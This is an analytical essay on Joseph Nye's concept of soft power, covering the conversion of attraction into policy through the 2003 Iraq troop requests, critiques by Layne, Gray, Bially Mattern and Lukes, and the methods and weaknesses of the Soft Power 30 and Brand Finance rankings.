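# Soft power and the conversion of persuasion into policy

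## What soft power means and where conversion can fail

Soft power is the ability to get what one wants from others by attracting and persuading them, rather than by using force, threats or money, which are the tools of hard power. The American political scientist Joseph Nye (1937–2025), a Harvard professor who also served in the State and Defense Departments, coined the term in 1990, and politicians took it up well beyond the United States. Martin Kramer (2026), in *Session 7: Joseph Nye and Soft Power*, recounts that the Chinese president Hu Jintao publicly embraced the idea and that China's foreign minister invited Nye to discuss how the country might acquire more soft power.

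Foreigners may watch a country's films, send their children to its universities and admire its constitution while their government votes against it at the United Nations. Conversion is the step from having such assets, or from having changed people's minds, to changing a decision. It is much harder to observe than whether people like a country, and Nye said less about it than one might expect, given that he spent two decades revising his definition of soft power.

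### From American decline to a definition

Nye started from a debate about whether the United States was finished as the leading power. His book *Bound to Lead* (1990) opens with the sentence "Americans are worried about national decline," as Jenne and Tabor note in *Stretching the Soft Power Concept from Washington to Beijing*. In *Soft Power* (1990), an article that drew on the book, Nye reported that nearly half the American public believed in the decline. Those who did could point to the American share of world output, which had fallen from more than a third just after the Second World War to little more than a fifth in the 1980s. Nye answered that the early figure was artificially high because the war had strengthened the United States alone among the great powers, and that the share had since settled at around 23 percent.

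He also thought that American power should be judged by whether the United States could still get other countries to do what it wanted, not by its resources. Counts of armies and factories left out one of its means of doing so, which he called co-optive or soft power, the ability to "structure a situation so that other countries develop preferences" consistent with one's own. This first version of the idea relies heavily on institutions. The International Monetary Fund and the world trade agreement of the time embodied free-market principles close to American ones, so governments that worked within them tended to define their interests in ways that suited Washington.

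The most quoted definition of soft power now comes from Nye's book *Soft Power* (2004), which calls it "the ability to get what you want through attraction rather than coercion or payments." This version moves attraction to the centre and explicitly counts payment, like force, as hard power. Nye wrote it while the occupation of Iraq was going badly. Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* reproduces his complaint that colleagues at the time were describing soft power as a matter of cultural and commercial goods. He lengthened the definition again in *The Future of Power* (2011), where, according to Bakalov's *Whither Soft Power?* (2019), the means of soft power are "framing the agenda, persuading, and eliciting positive attraction."

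Bakalov also traces how Nye's definition of soft power changed. In 1990 Nye associated soft power with intangible resources such as culture and ideology. In 2004 he distinguished it from hard power by both behaviour and the tangibility of the resources, and by 2011 he used behaviour alone. A warship can therefore produce soft power. Replying to his critics in *Soft Power and US Foreign Policy* (2010), edited by Parmar and Cox, Nye gave the example of American naval vessels that made the United States more attractive to Indonesians by bringing relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami. Economic sanctions remain hard power, even when bloodless, because the country that imposes them means to coerce.

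### Resources, behaviour and outcomes

Nye names three main sources of soft power in the 2004 book and attaches a condition to each. A country's culture is a source where people find it attractive. Its political values are a source when it lives up to them at home and abroad. Its foreign policies are a source when others see them as legitimate and as having moral authority. For example, films that make the United States attractive in China or Latin America may put people off in Saudi Arabia or Pakistan, and racial segregation at home undercut American soft power in Africa in the 1950s.

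All of these are power resources, things an actor has that may or may not yield influence. Hard power resources can fail too. Britain and France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, but France fell. Among soft resources, American culture reportedly appealed to the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Il, who liked pizza and American videos, but this had no effect on his nuclear programme. Nye therefore separates the resource from the behaviour it may produce, and both from the outcome. A popular film industry is a resource, attracting foreigners to the country that made the films is a behaviour, and their government signing a treaty it would otherwise have refused is an outcome. Polls and focus groups can show that the films attract people, but Nye writes that whether attraction produces the outcome "has to be judged in particular cases." Critics dispute whether attraction is a form of power, but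 even on Nye's terms, a country that others admire but do not follow has only the resources for power.

Attraction also differs from persuasion, which moves people by argument. An ambassador persuades a minister by making the case for a treaty until the minister agrees. A minister who is attracted goes along out of admiration or a sense of shared values, without needing an argument for the treaty. In agenda-setting, a powerful state shapes the list of options so that others drop demands that have come to look unrealistic, though their opinions may not change. Nye counts this as soft power and places it between payment and attraction on a spectrum that begins with coercion. Polls and experiments are poorly suited to studying agenda-setting because they record what people think, and a government can drop a demand as hopeless without coming to see any other country more favorably.

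### Two routes and two kinds of goal

Attraction can affect a government directly or indirectly. On the direct route, ideas from abroad change the mind of a leader or official without first changing public opinion. Nye's example, in Parmar and Cox's volume, is Alexander Yakovlev, who picked up ideas in the United States that later influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. On the indirect route, foreign ideas change public opinion, which then makes a policy easier or harder for leaders to adopt. Bakalov rightly criticizes Nye for never describing in much detail how either route works.

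A government can win over a foreign leader by the direct route and still not get the policy it wants. The Mexican president Vicente Fox wanted to help George W. Bush in 2003 by supporting a second United Nations resolution on Iraq, but Mexican public opinion held him back. Fox's goodwill would have been enough only if he had been a pivotal decision-maker, someone whose change of mind would by itself change the decision. Such people are easier to find in autocracies. Nye observes that the United States obtained bases in authoritarian Uzbekistan far more easily than it could move troops across democratic Turkey, where the public and parliament had turned against it.

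Nye also follows the political scientist Arnold Wolfers in distinguishing two kinds of goal. Specific or "possession" goals are things like a vote, a base or a battalion. General or "milieu" goals concern a country's environment, such as the spread of democracy, human rights and open markets. Nye expects soft power to help most with general goals, and hard power to matter more for preventing attacks, policing borders and protecting allies. That is plausible, but it means the boldest claims for soft power are the hardest to check. Any shift toward a world more congenial to the United States would be gradual and hard to date, and many other causes would contribute to it over the same decades. A specific request gets an answer on a known date, which makes it a far more informative test of soft power, though a harsher one than Nye would choose.

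### A request for troops, stage by stage

Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012), in *In Search of Soft Power*, objected that Nye's account was difficult, if not impossible, to test. Nye had remarked that American music and films were more popular in Britain, France and Germany than twenty years earlier, while American policies had less support there. Does that count for soft power or against it? They could not tell. Their remedy was to spell out what has to happen between a message and a policy. The resulting conversion chain has six stages:

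1. A government sends a message to an audience in another country.
2. At least one relevant audience there receives it.
3. People in that country interpret the message and discuss it among themselves.
4. Their views or priorities change in a way that matters politically.
5. The change shifts the political costs and benefits that their leaders face.
6. The leaders judge that the benefits of a new policy outweigh its costs, and they adopt it.

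Kroenig and colleagues, in Bakalov's summary, describe a shorter chain, from message to changed attitudes to changed behaviour. The longer version is more useful because it separates changed opinion from changed political costs, and conversion can fail in many ways between the two. The American search for partners in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 shows how a request for troops can fail at every stage.

Washington entered the period with less capacity to reach foreign audiences. The United States Information Agency, which ran much of the country's public diplomacy (a government's open efforts to influence publics abroad), had 12,000 employees at its peak in the 1960s and 6,715 when the State Department absorbed it at the end of the 1990s. Academic and cultural exchanges fell from 45,000 in 1995 to 29,000 in 2001. These figures come from a 2004 essay by Nye that Kramer reprints. Conversion can also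 fail because a government chooses to take its request to ministers in private and never makes a case to their voters.

A government's message may reach hardly anyone. Nye reported in the same essay that 2 percent of Arabs listened to the Voice of America, the American government's international broadcaster, on the eve of the September 11 attacks.

People who receive a message may interpret it differently than the sender intended, or find it irrelevant. After the September 11 attacks, the United States produced television advertisements about how well American society treated its Muslims. They had little effect. According to critics cited by Nye, many people in the region cared more about American policy than about conditions in America. A request for troops runs the same risk. Washington may present it as part of a common effort to disarm a dictator, but people abroad may see it as an invitation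 to join somebody else's war. Local politicians and newspapers influence which view they take. Admiration can even work against the sender. Goldsmith and Horiuchi point out that people who admire the United States for its respect for human rights may be less inclined to support it over the detentions at Guantánamo Bay.

They disagree with Nye about which views have to change. They argue that a leader deciding about troops cares how the public will react to that decision, and very little about the popularity of Nike goods or the Bill of Rights. Liking a country influences how people see its policies but does not fully determine their view. Gallup International asked people in dozens of countries whether American foreign policy had a positive effect on their country, a negative effect or none. Counting only positive answers would make Bulgaria and Turkey look alike, at 15 and 14 percent, but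 28 percent of Bulgarians and 66 percent of Turks said the effect was negative.

Public opinion, whether hostile or friendly, puts pressure on a government only if voters will judge their leaders by the issue, a condition political scientists call salience. The Iraq war was highly salient. In the second half of 2003, newspapers outside the United States ran about ten times as many articles on the war as on the International Criminal Court, from which Washington was then trying to exempt its nationals through bilateral agreements. Botswana's government signed such an agreement despite objections from news media, opposition parties and campaign groups. Over Iraq, members of the Turkish parliament received hundreds of text messages a day telling them to say no to war. In Bulgaria, where most people were neutral or undecided, protests stayed muted.

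Leaders then weigh these drawbacks against their other goals. Bulgaria's government hoped for American help in joining NATO. Parliament approved Bulgaria's participation in Iraq by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions, and Bulgarian troops went. The Turkish cabinet, expecting $26 billion in support, agreed to let American forces open a northern front from Turkish soil, but parliament refused on 1 March 2003. (That vote was about basing American soldiers, which is similar to a troop request but not the same.) Canada, Britain and Australia had all sent forces to Afghanistan and considered sending them to Iraq. Canada, where negative views of American foreign policy outnumbered positive ones by 31 percentage points, stayed out. Australia and Britain, where the gaps were 20 and 12 points, took part.

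These comparisons are only suggestive. Canada and Australia are only eleven points apart, and Bulgaria's wish to join NATO could explain its answer regardless of public opinion. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's statistics across 58 countries are stronger evidence than these cases, and they point to a large effect of opinion on troop decisions. Even when a country sends troops, that proves little about attraction, because the country may have been paid, and payment is hard power by definition. Nye cites an estimate that the United States would have to spend $250 million to fund the participation of Poland, Ukraine, Nicaragua and others in the occupation.

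Nye's examples are also lopsided. In his cases from 2003, which include Turkey, Mexico and Chile, public opinion blocked an American request because dislike of the United States gave leaders a reason to refuse. It is harder for popularity to persuade a reluctant government to agree, and Nye has fewer examples of this. One is Argentina in the early 1990s, whose government supported American policy at the United Nations and in the Balkans. He credits that support to goodwill earned by Jimmy Carter's human rights policy in the 1970s.

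The risks of failure also compound. If each of the six stages had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, a message would get through all of them about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is hypothetical and real stages are not independent, but the calculation shows how a campaign can do well at whichever stage is measured and still rarely change policy.

### Which evidence tests which stages

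Most researchers who study soft power observe one or two stages and infer the rest. Budgets and broadcasting hours are evidence of sending, and audience surveys are evidence of reception. Rankings of countries mostly tally resources and reputation, which a country has before it sends any message. Experiments in which researchers show a message to some randomly chosen people abroad and withhold it from others are a good test of how people interpret the message and whether it changes their views. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people saw the message because they already liked the country and sought it out. However, because the researchers deliver the message, these experiments don't test ordinary reception, and no government in them has to decide anything. Natural experiments, in which chance or geography determined who could hear a broadcast, do test ordinary reception and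 sometimes also measure what people did afterwards.

Cross-national statistical studies compare opinion in many countries with what the governments then did. They cover roughly the steps that the experiments leave out, which are the shift in political costs and the decision itself. However, they can get the direction of causation wrong. As Goldsmith and Horiuchi acknowledge, a leader who already means to join a war may persuade the public beforehand, and opinion will then seem to have caused a policy that the leader already intended. Only detailed reconstructions of single decisions, from records and testimony, directly examine how leaders weighed the political costs. Nye, in Parmar and Cox's volume, treats polls as a first approximation and leaves it to such reconstructions to determine how much opinion mattered relative to other causes. Field experiments on officials test the direct route,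 in which the person persuaded may also be the person who acts, without involving the public.

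## Theoretical disputes over whether attraction is a form of power

The conversion chain sets out what has to happen before attraction can change a policy. Nye's critics raise incompatible objections. Christopher Layne, an American scholar of international relations, thinks this almost never happens because attraction is too weak to move governments. The theorist Janice Bially Mattern thinks Nye misunderstood attraction, which she regards as a kind of force.

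### Whether any outcome could count against it

Goldsmith and Horiuchi called Nye's account of soft power difficult to test because its supporters can explain away results that seem to count against it. Suppose a government whose people admire the United States receives an American request. If the government agrees, a believer in soft power will credit attraction. If it refuses, the believer can reply that the policy was unattractive, that the two countries did not share the relevant values, or that the effect needs another decade.

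In a chapter of Parmar and Cox's volume, Layne argues that soft power may just be a new name for causes that scholars already study. Nye credits the long peace in Western Europe partly to shared values. Other scholars credit democracy or the institutions the Europeans built, and Layne asks what soft power explains that these do not. He also can't tell whether legitimacy, which Nye treats as central, is supposed to come from working through international institutions, from shared values or from both.

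Nye also gives two accounts of what attraction does, as the British scholar Edward Lock points out in *Soft Power and Strategy*. In one, soft power changes what foreigners value, as when American films and television spread the idea of the rule of law in China. In the other, democratic values attract only people who already hold them, so soft power changes policies but not values. Together, the two accounts can explain both a Chinese viewer who comes to favour independent courts and one who is unmoved.

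Hall (2010), in *An Unclear Attraction*, examined whether soft power is a suitable analytical category. Nye replied to Layne that soft power is a concept, not a theory, and that realists, who explain world politics by states' pursuit of security, can use it as readily as their liberal rivals. This is partly fair, since nobody tries to falsify the concept of military power either, only particular claims about what armies achieve.

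Calling soft power a concept does not defend Nye's specific claims that it helped to win the Cold War and that attraction to American democracy led new NATO members to send troops to Iraq. Nye himself set a demanding standard for such claims in his 1990 article, reprinted in *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (Nye, 2023), where he wrote that the proof of power lies in "the ability to change the behavior of states." By that standard, the objection succeeds against any general statement that attraction matters in world politics, but not against one that names a request, a government and a date.

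### Whether governments act on anything but interests

Layne's main argument would hold even if the concept were perfectly clear. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders make foreign policy, and publics do not.
2. On questions of security, leaders respond to threats and opportunities abroad, and they can ignore or manage opinion at home.
3. Leaders rarely do anything because they like another country.
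4. Winning over a foreign public therefore changes little in what its government does when the stakes are high.

His historical example is Woodrow Wilson, whom huge crowds adored when he came to Europe after the First World War. Georges Clemenceau and David Lloyd George defended French and British interests no less stubbornly at the Versailles negotiations. In the early 1980s most West Germans opposed the stationing of American Pershing II missiles in their country, but Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government accepted them. American voters turned against the Iraq war in the 2006 congressional elections, and George W. Bush responded by sending more troops. Barack Obama was enormously popular in Europe in April 2009 but could not persuade the European members of NATO to add significantly to their forces in Afghanistan.

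I̶n̶ these cases vary a good deal in what they can prove.

The 2006 election concerned Americans' opinion of their own government's war, not attraction to a foreign country. Kohl's decision shows that a government can override a hostile public. Obama's failure is the most informative case because he was very popular and made a specific request. It counts against the idea that liking a leader is enough, but not against Goldsmith and Horiuchi's narrower view that Europeans' opinion of the Afghan war would matter, rather than their opinion of Obama.

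Layne's second premise is also in tension with his own evidence. He cites the Bush administration's campaign to sell the invasion of Iraq to show that governments control opinion, but governments would have little reason to run such campaigns if opinion could not hurt them. Layne also accepts that ideas affect policy, usually through the elites who make it, which leaves Nye's direct route open.

Nye replies in the same volume that Layne's picture of state control is too simple because it leaves out direct effects on policymakers, differences of degree, and the way attraction combines with other causes. He cites Georgi Shakhnazarov, an aide to Gorbachev, who recalled that he, Gorbachev and their colleagues "were double thinkers," outwardly orthodox while entertaining other ideas. Layne answers such testimony by arguing that Soviet economic weakness and the American arms build-up are easier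 to trace as causes, which is true but does not show that they mattered more.

Layne's argument is stronger than Nye's in the case of the new NATO members. Layne reports that officials in East Central Europe say openly that they supported Washington over Iraq because they feared Russia and wanted American protection. Nye would need evidence that, among countries that feared Russia equally, those that admired American democracy more also gave more support. Their being democratic and sending troops is not enough to show this.

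Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the American and British governments, attacked soft power as a policy tool in *Hard Power and Soft Power* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2011). He argued that soft power depends on the free choices of foreigners, so a government hardly needs a policy to attract those whose interests and culture already incline them to agree, and will fail to attract those whose interests or culture incline them against it. Gray also thought that the matching names "hard" and "soft" lead officials to assume the two have similar weight, and so to overlook how little choice they have between them.

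The dilemma leaves out governments with conflicting interests. Turkey's cabinet and parliament gave opposite answers to the same American request in 2003, which suggests that Turkish interests did not dictate the answer. In such cases, a modest shift in opinion might change the decision. Gray's argument about control is stronger. Officials cannot order foreigners to admire a constitution the way a general can order a bombardment. Nye granted much of this in a passage that Duck of Minerva reproduces. He wrote that soft power's success depends more on the target than hard power's does, that its results are slow, and that governments do not fully control its instruments because culture belongs largely to civil society.

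### Attraction as a form of force

Bially Mattern argues that Nye never settles where attraction comes from. He sometimes writes as if some values were naturally appealing and sometimes as if people had to be persuaded of them. She finds neither account adequate. In her view, what counts as attractive depends on how people describe the world and themselves, and they fight over those descriptions. A speaker wins by leaving the audience little room to refuse, which she calls representational force. If attraction arises this way, soft power is coercion through words.

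In 2001, for example, George W. Bush said that other nations were either with the United States or with the terrorists. A government that saw itself as an enemy of terrorism could decline only by accepting a description of itself that it could not bear. Jenne and Tabor give a similar example from Bially Mattern, in which Washington got other countries to accept that terrorism was too great a risk to live with and so justified wider powers for the state. *Traversing the soft/hard power binary*, a study of the territorial dispute between China and Japan, extends the argument and holds that soft and hard power constitute each other, so neither can exist alone.

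Geraldo Zahran and Leonardo Ramos reach a related conclusion by drawing on Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist who argued that a dominant group rules through a mixture of consent and coercion. In their reading, soft power wins consent to general principles that keep the dominant group on top while giving others some satisfaction, and coercion backs that consent even when nobody is coerced.

Nye accepted that some American soft power involves verbal fighting and that fear can produce attraction, as when hostages grow attached to their captors, but he denied that all attraction works this way. He argued that world politics contains too many countries and groups with different values for any one power to control how everyone talks, and that if the United States had such control, there would be far more agreement. Shared values also constrain the country that promotes them, since others can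 hold it to its own principles. In his 2021 retrospective, Nye returned to the boundary between coercion and voluntary choice, illustrating it with sharp power, which works through deception, censorship or pressure.

I think the argument is weak where it moves from "people construct attraction through language" to "attraction is force." People agree on the meanings of most words without threatening each other.

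To establish coercion, a critic has to show that the speaker imposed a penalty for refusal. Bush's statement arguably passes that test, because he commanded the world's strongest army. A Czech student who came away impressed from an American-run seminar in Salzburg is a much weaker example of coercion.

Even where Bially Mattern is right, the influence she renames is no smaller. If rhetoric trapped governments into policies they would otherwise have refused, words changed those policies, which is more than Layne would allow. In her account, representational force works in public, where refusing is embarrassing, so anonymous surveys could miss it.

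### How preferences form, and whose interests they serve

The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power. One party may defeat another in an open dispute, keep the dispute off the agenda, or shape what the other party wants so that no dispute arises. Nye agreed that soft power includes the second and third. Lukes objected that Nye lumped together very different ways of shaping what people want, because he judged them all by whether the powerful party gets what it wants. A public's support for a treaty would count as a success for soft power whether people had examined good evidence for it or been misled about its drawbacks. Lukes therefore called the concept a blunt instrument, and he wanted analysts to ask whether influence works through people's reason and whether it leaves them more or less able to judge their own interests.

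Nye replied that he meant the term to be descriptive. Osama bin Laden had soft power, and it is "not necessarily better to twist minds than to twist arms," he wrote in a passage quoted by Duck of Minerva. Analysts can still distinguish indoctrination from free choice within the category. He defended his focus on the party exercising power by arguing that that party can set agendas and make things look attractive that otherwise would not.

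Nye's reply answers the moral side of Lukes's objection better than the explanatory side, because a description of influence has to include how the influence works, and Nye leaves that to others. Baumann and Cramer's verdict in *Power, Soft or Deep?* seems about right. They find Nye's account too confused to be of much analytical use, but they credit him with identifying a real and neglected form of power, the power to influence other people's will and not only their actions.

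It is also unclear who holds the power when attraction changes behavior. Lock imagines a teenager who buys fashionable clothes to impress a classmate. The teenager feels powerful, but the parents see a child obeying fashion. Similarly, the United States may benefit when people abroad admire democracy, but it does not own democracy and cannot decide alone what it means. If a country adopts free elections because respectable states are now expected to hold them, crediting the change to American power requires some reason to think it would not have happened without the United States.

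The Saudi government helped to spread an attractive set of ideas, lost control of their appeal, and ended up less secure. The royal family had agreed to propagate Wahhabism, a strict form of Islam, to placate the country's clerics. In an excerpt from his 2004 book that Kramer reprints in *Session 7*, Nye describes how its appeal came to benefit bin Laden, who wanted to overthrow the royal family. Evidence that people find something attractive is therefore not enough to establish who gains power from it.

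### Sorting hard power from soft

Hard and soft power are difficult to tell apart because the same resource can serve either. A fleet can threaten a port or bring it food, and a loan can buy a vote or earn gratitude. Leslie Gelb, an American foreign policy analyst, concluded that "soft power now seems to mean everything," and Layne agreed.

Nye admitted that he had caused some of the confusion. In 1990 he was arguing with scholars who, he joked, recognized something as a power resource only if they could drop it on a city or on their own foot, so he overstressed the intangible. Intangibility does not make power soft, since threats are intangible too. Nye repeated to Gelb and Layne his distinction between resources and behaviour, arguing that although many kinds of resource can produce soft power, not every kind of behaviour is soft.

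The American political scientist David Baldwin had already argued that no list of resources can settle the matter, because a statement about power is incomplete until it specifies whom the power is over (its domain) and which matters it covers (its scope). Nye adopted the point and gave the example of tanks, which may win a battle in a desert but be useless in a swamp.

A Duck of Minerva post from June 2025, shortly after Nye's death, argued that the term "soft power" still caused problems despite his clarifications. In ordinary use, "hard" and "soft" each combine a type of capability with a way of using it. This makes it difficult to discuss armed forces that attract or cultural resources that coerce, even though Washington regularly uses its forces to build ties with allies and display its technology. The post criticizes Nye's vocabulary but calls his insights arguably more important than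 ever.

Sorting by behaviour preserves the distinction between hard and soft power, but it creates a problem that Nye rarely acknowledged. Whether soft power produced compliance depends on why the other government complied, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Layne, for example, treats American aid to Western Europe under the Marshall Plan as hard power because the money helped governments in France and Italy hold off their Communist parties. But the aid may also have made Europeans admire the United States. A historian who credits the resulting alliance to either kind of power is assuming what motivated those governments. It is better to compare governments that received similar money and protection but whose people saw the request differently.

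### What failure would look like

Kroenig, McAdam and Weber (2010), in *Taking Soft Power Seriously*, set three conditions under which soft power should work. The state must be able to reach its target in a functioning marketplace of ideas, where people can hear and weigh competing views. It must persuade the target to change its attitude on a relevant issue, and that new attitude must influence an international political outcome. They probed the argument using American efforts in the Iraq War, the war on terror and the promotion of democracy.

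The conditions separate kinds of failure that Nye's definition groups together. If a dictator controls the press and jams foreign radio, the first condition is missing and attraction has not been properly tested. If people hear the message but keep their old opinion, as seems to have happened with the television advertisements about Muslim life in America, persuasion has failed. If people change their minds about the issue but their government does not change its policy, conversion has failed. Only this last result bears directly on whether a shift in public opinion changes policy.

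If researchers decide whether the third condition holds by looking at whether the outcome changed, then soft power can never fail when its conditions are met, which revives the complaint that the theory is untestable. They have to establish beforehand that the people in question can influence the decision. A parliament that must approve a deployment can, and so can an electorate that will vote within months on an issue it cares about. The first condition is also open to dispute. Layne contends that even democracies lack a competitive marketplace of ideas in foreign policy, because governments dominate it. If he is right, the conditions are rarely met anywhere, and soft power would be a sound idea that seldom applies.

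Kramer's August 2026 reassessment in *Session 7* shows which of Nye's larger hopes cannot be tested in this way. Nye wrote that force cannot impose democracy, but Kramer observes that he never showed attraction could produce it in the Middle East either. By 2015 Nye was saying that the United States could not fix the region's turmoil and had to contain it. A claim that attraction will eventually transform a region cannot be checked if it specifies neither a date nor a decision.

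A more modest claim can still be defended against these objections. If one government's message improves opinion of a specific request among people who can influence another government's decision, or changes the mind of the official who will make it, the second government should be more likely to agree than a similar government whose people did not change their minds, provided both face the same threats and are offered the same payments. The difference should be largest where a government's other interests are evenly balanced, because Gray is right that attraction adds little when those interests all favor the same decision. Layne's argument implies that there will be little or no difference on serious questions of security. A single refusal would not disprove a claim about likelihood, but the claim would be false if governments facing many such requests responded no differently after opinion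 had improved.

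## What soft power rankings measure

Testing whether attraction changes a government's decisions requires a way to measure attraction. The best-known measures are annual rankings that reduce a country's soft power to a single score. In January 2026 Brand Finance, a London consultancy that values brands, gave the United States the highest score, 74.9 out of 100. It gave North Korea 38.9, slightly more than Estonia or Costa Rica.

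A result like North Korea's raises doubts about construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A ranking can be carefully calculated from a very large survey and still measure something other than soft power.

### Inside the Soft Power 30

Portland, a communications consultancy that works for governments among others, published the Soft Power 30 from 2015 to 2019. Its creator, Jonathan McClory, in *The Soft Power 30*, explained in the first edition that earlier attempts had mostly relied on polls, which record perceptions but not the assets behind them. He combined polls with statistics in six groups, or sub-indices:

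- Government covers individual freedom, human development, violence and the effectiveness of the state.
- Culture includes tourist arrivals, the success of the music industry and sporting results.
- Engagement counts embassies, foreign aid and memberships of international organisations.
- Education covers foreign students, the quality of universities and academic output.
- Enterprise covers innovation, competitiveness and the ease of starting and running a business.
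- Digital covers internet access, online public services and diplomacy on social media.

In the polls, people in other countries rated each country from 0 to 10 in seven categories: food, technology products, luxury goods, culture, friendliness to visitors, appeal as a place to live, and conduct in world affairs.

Portland had to put embassies and music sales on one scale before adding them together. McClory and Harvey described the method in 2016. For most metrics, a country's score is (x − min) / (max − min), where x is its own figure and min and max are the lowest and highest in the sample. If the smallest diplomatic network has 50 missions and the largest has 250, a country with 150 missions scores 50%. If a country with 350 missions then joins the sample, the first country's score falls to 33% with the same 150 missions.

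McClory and Harvey weighted all metrics within a sub-index equally because they found no justification in the literature for unequal weights. They gave the statistics 70% of the final score and the polls 30%, to favour resources that are "objective and tangible."

For the last edition of *The Soft Power 30*, McClory (2019) changed the split between statistics and polls to 65/35 because the polls had improved. They had grown from about 7,250 people in 20 countries to 12,500 in 25, and they were more up to date than the statistics, which always came from the previous year. He also explained that the original split was chosen rather than calculated with a formula, and that it favored the statistics because they were closer to what a government could change through policy. That is sensible for a tool designed for governments, but it is not evidence that embassies or universities produce more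 influence than a good reputation does.

The choice of weights affected the rankings. In 2015 the United States came third overall, having ranked first on the statistics and sixteenth in the polls. In 2019 Sweden came fourth with 77.41 points, just ahead of the United States with 77.40.

Portland used statistical regression to weight the seven polling categories by how well each rating predicted whether people viewed a country favourably. In 2019 the weights ranged from 5.2% to 31%. A measure of conversion would instead give most weight to the factors that best predict whether governments agree to a country's requests, and those might be quite different.

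McClory wrote in 2019 that the index's results rank "the potential for influence" and not influence itself. He cited Nye's model of conversion, which has five steps: resources, objectives, conversion, the target's response and the outcome. He placed the index at the first step.

Even as a count of resources, the index relied heavily on Facebook in one area. Facebook was Portland's partner in the project and supplied 40% of the data for the Digital sub-index. China, which came last of the 30 countries in 2015, did poorly on that sub-index. It bans Facebook at home and had made little effort to reach foreigners through it. China did worst in the polls, where respondents had little confidence in its foreign policy, and its censorship and limits on individual rights hurt its government score. A government that reached foreigners through television or scholarships instead of Facebook would get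 no credit for doing so on that part of the Digital sub-index.

### First place with the 26th-best reputation

Brand Finance's *Global Soft Power Index 2026* (2026) relies entirely on an online survey and uses no statistics on embassies or universities. The firm surveyed 159,459 people in 102 markets in September and October 2025. Each respondent reports how well they know each country in a random selection of the 193 United Nations members, then rates only those they know at least a little. They score a country's reputation from 0 to 10 and its influence in their own country from 0 to 5, and they choose which of 35 attributes apply to it, such as "trustworthy" or "food the world loves."

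Influence makes up 30% of a country's final score, familiarity 10%, reputation 10% and the attributes 50%. With each component on a scale of 0 to 100, the calculation is roughly:

Score = 0.3 × influence + 0.1 × familiarity + 0.1 × reputation + 0.5 × attributes

In 2026, the United States ranked first for influence and familiarity but 26th for reputation. Switzerland ranked first for reputation and seventh overall, with 63.2 points. The component scores below are invented, but their totals are close to the real ones.

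| Component | Weight | Country like the United States | Points | Country like Switzerland | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 30% | 90 | 27.0 | 55 | 16.5 |
| Familiarity | 10% | 95 | 9.5 | 75 | 7.5 |
| Reputation | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | 80 | 8.0 |
| Attributes | 50% | 64 | 32.0 | 62 | 31.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 75.0 | | 63.0 |

The second country leads by 15 points on reputation, but this adds only 1.5 points to its total. The first country's lead of 35 points on influence adds 10.5. If influence and reputation swapped weights, the totals would be 70 and 68. With the actual weights, the first country would still win if its reputation score were zero.

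This helps explain some otherwise puzzling results. In 2025 the United States reached its highest score ever, 79.5, while its reputation fell four places to 15th, according to BIDD's repost of Brand Finance's announcement, *Brand Finance Global Soft Power Index 2025*. In 2026 it lost 4.6 points, the largest fall of any country, but stayed first. Brand Finance's *US sees steepest decline out of all 193 nation brands* (2026) reports that the country fell 68 places for generosity and 50 for good relations with other countries. The firm's chairman, David Haigh, attributed the country's continued lead partly to Donald Trump's ability to set the global agenda. China gained 0.7 points, reaching 73.5, and overtook the United States on reputation, where it now ranks 18th.

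Brand Finance gives influence the most weight of its three headline measures because it defines soft power by its effects. Measuring effects is reasonable, but the firm asks respondents how influential a country is, not how it gets its way. Their answers can therefore reflect coercion, which the firm's own definition of soft power excludes. A Canadian exporter facing American tariffs and an admirer of American universities could both truthfully give the United States the top score.

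Brand Finance's research on where perceptions come from points to a similar problem. In a pilot study in Brazil, China, France, India and the United States, using a country's products or services was the experience most strongly linked to its perceived influence. Brand Finance concludes that influence has less to do with affection than with usefulness and reliance. A country that depends on another's software may well have to listen to it, even without being attracted to it.

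### What the scores of Russia and North Korea imply

Russia came 14th in 2026 with 58.7 points, up 0.6, in the fourth year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It finished ahead of the Netherlands, Australia, Denmark and Norway, and 17 points ahead of Ukraine. North Korea gained 2.4 points and rose 12 places to 63rd, the fastest climb in the top 100.

If the index measures attraction, its ranking implies that people abroad find Russia more attractive than Norway, which may be true in some countries. Brand Finance links Russia's gain to high regard in China and rising regard in India, Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and Brazil, and a Western reader could underestimate how well Russia is liked there. The firm's weighting of markets also raises Russia's score. Half the weight is divided equally among markets and half by population, so China and India, which have about 35% of the world's people,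 supply roughly a fifth of the total weight before an adjustment for familiarity.

North Korea's rise is harder to explain this way. Brand Finance attributes it to the visibility of the country's hard power after North Korea joined Russia's war. Some of the improvement came from respondents in Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Egypt, but perceptions of North Korea's influence also rose in countries that consider it an adversary, including the United States. An American respondent who reads about North Korean soldiers in Europe and decides that the country has become more influential therefore raises its soft power score.

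Brand Finance acknowledges that authoritarian states can gain from military visibility and propaganda without having much substantive soft power, but it still includes those gains in its soft power score. It explains Israel's loss of 3.0 points after two years of war in Gaza differently, arguing that using force damages countries that claim liberal democratic values, though it may help authoritarian ones. That could be true, but an explanation that is offered after the scores and covers both a rise and a fall has the same weakness that Goldsmith and Horiuchi found in Nye's theory. Recalculating the ranking without the influence question would be a better check, since it would show how much of Russia's position depends on people finding it powerful.

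### Testing construct validity

*An Overdue Critical Look at Soft Power Measurement* (Yun, 2018) examines the construct validity of the Soft Power 30, which Yun chose because Nye had recognised it as an exemplary index of soft power resources. Yun found that the index confuses the means of soft power with its outcomes and leaves out the military, which he considers an essential soft power resource.

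Counting foreign students can confuse means with outcomes. A country may attract students because people already admire it, and those students may then go home and speak well of it. An index that counts them as a resource already includes some of the success that the resource is supposed to explain. Yun's point about the military fits Nye's later view that even warships can attract. Portland left out armed forces even when people admire them, while Brand Finance's question about influence allows a feared military to raise a country's score.

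McClory argued that his 2015 results were accurate because they resembled those of the Anholt-GfK Roper Nation Brand Index, an older ranking of countries' images. The two had the same top five countries, in a slightly different order, and nine of the same top ten. This makes it less likely that Portland's results were a fluke of its method. But two rankings can agree because rich, famous countries score well on both, and in that case their agreement is weak evidence that they measure soft power.

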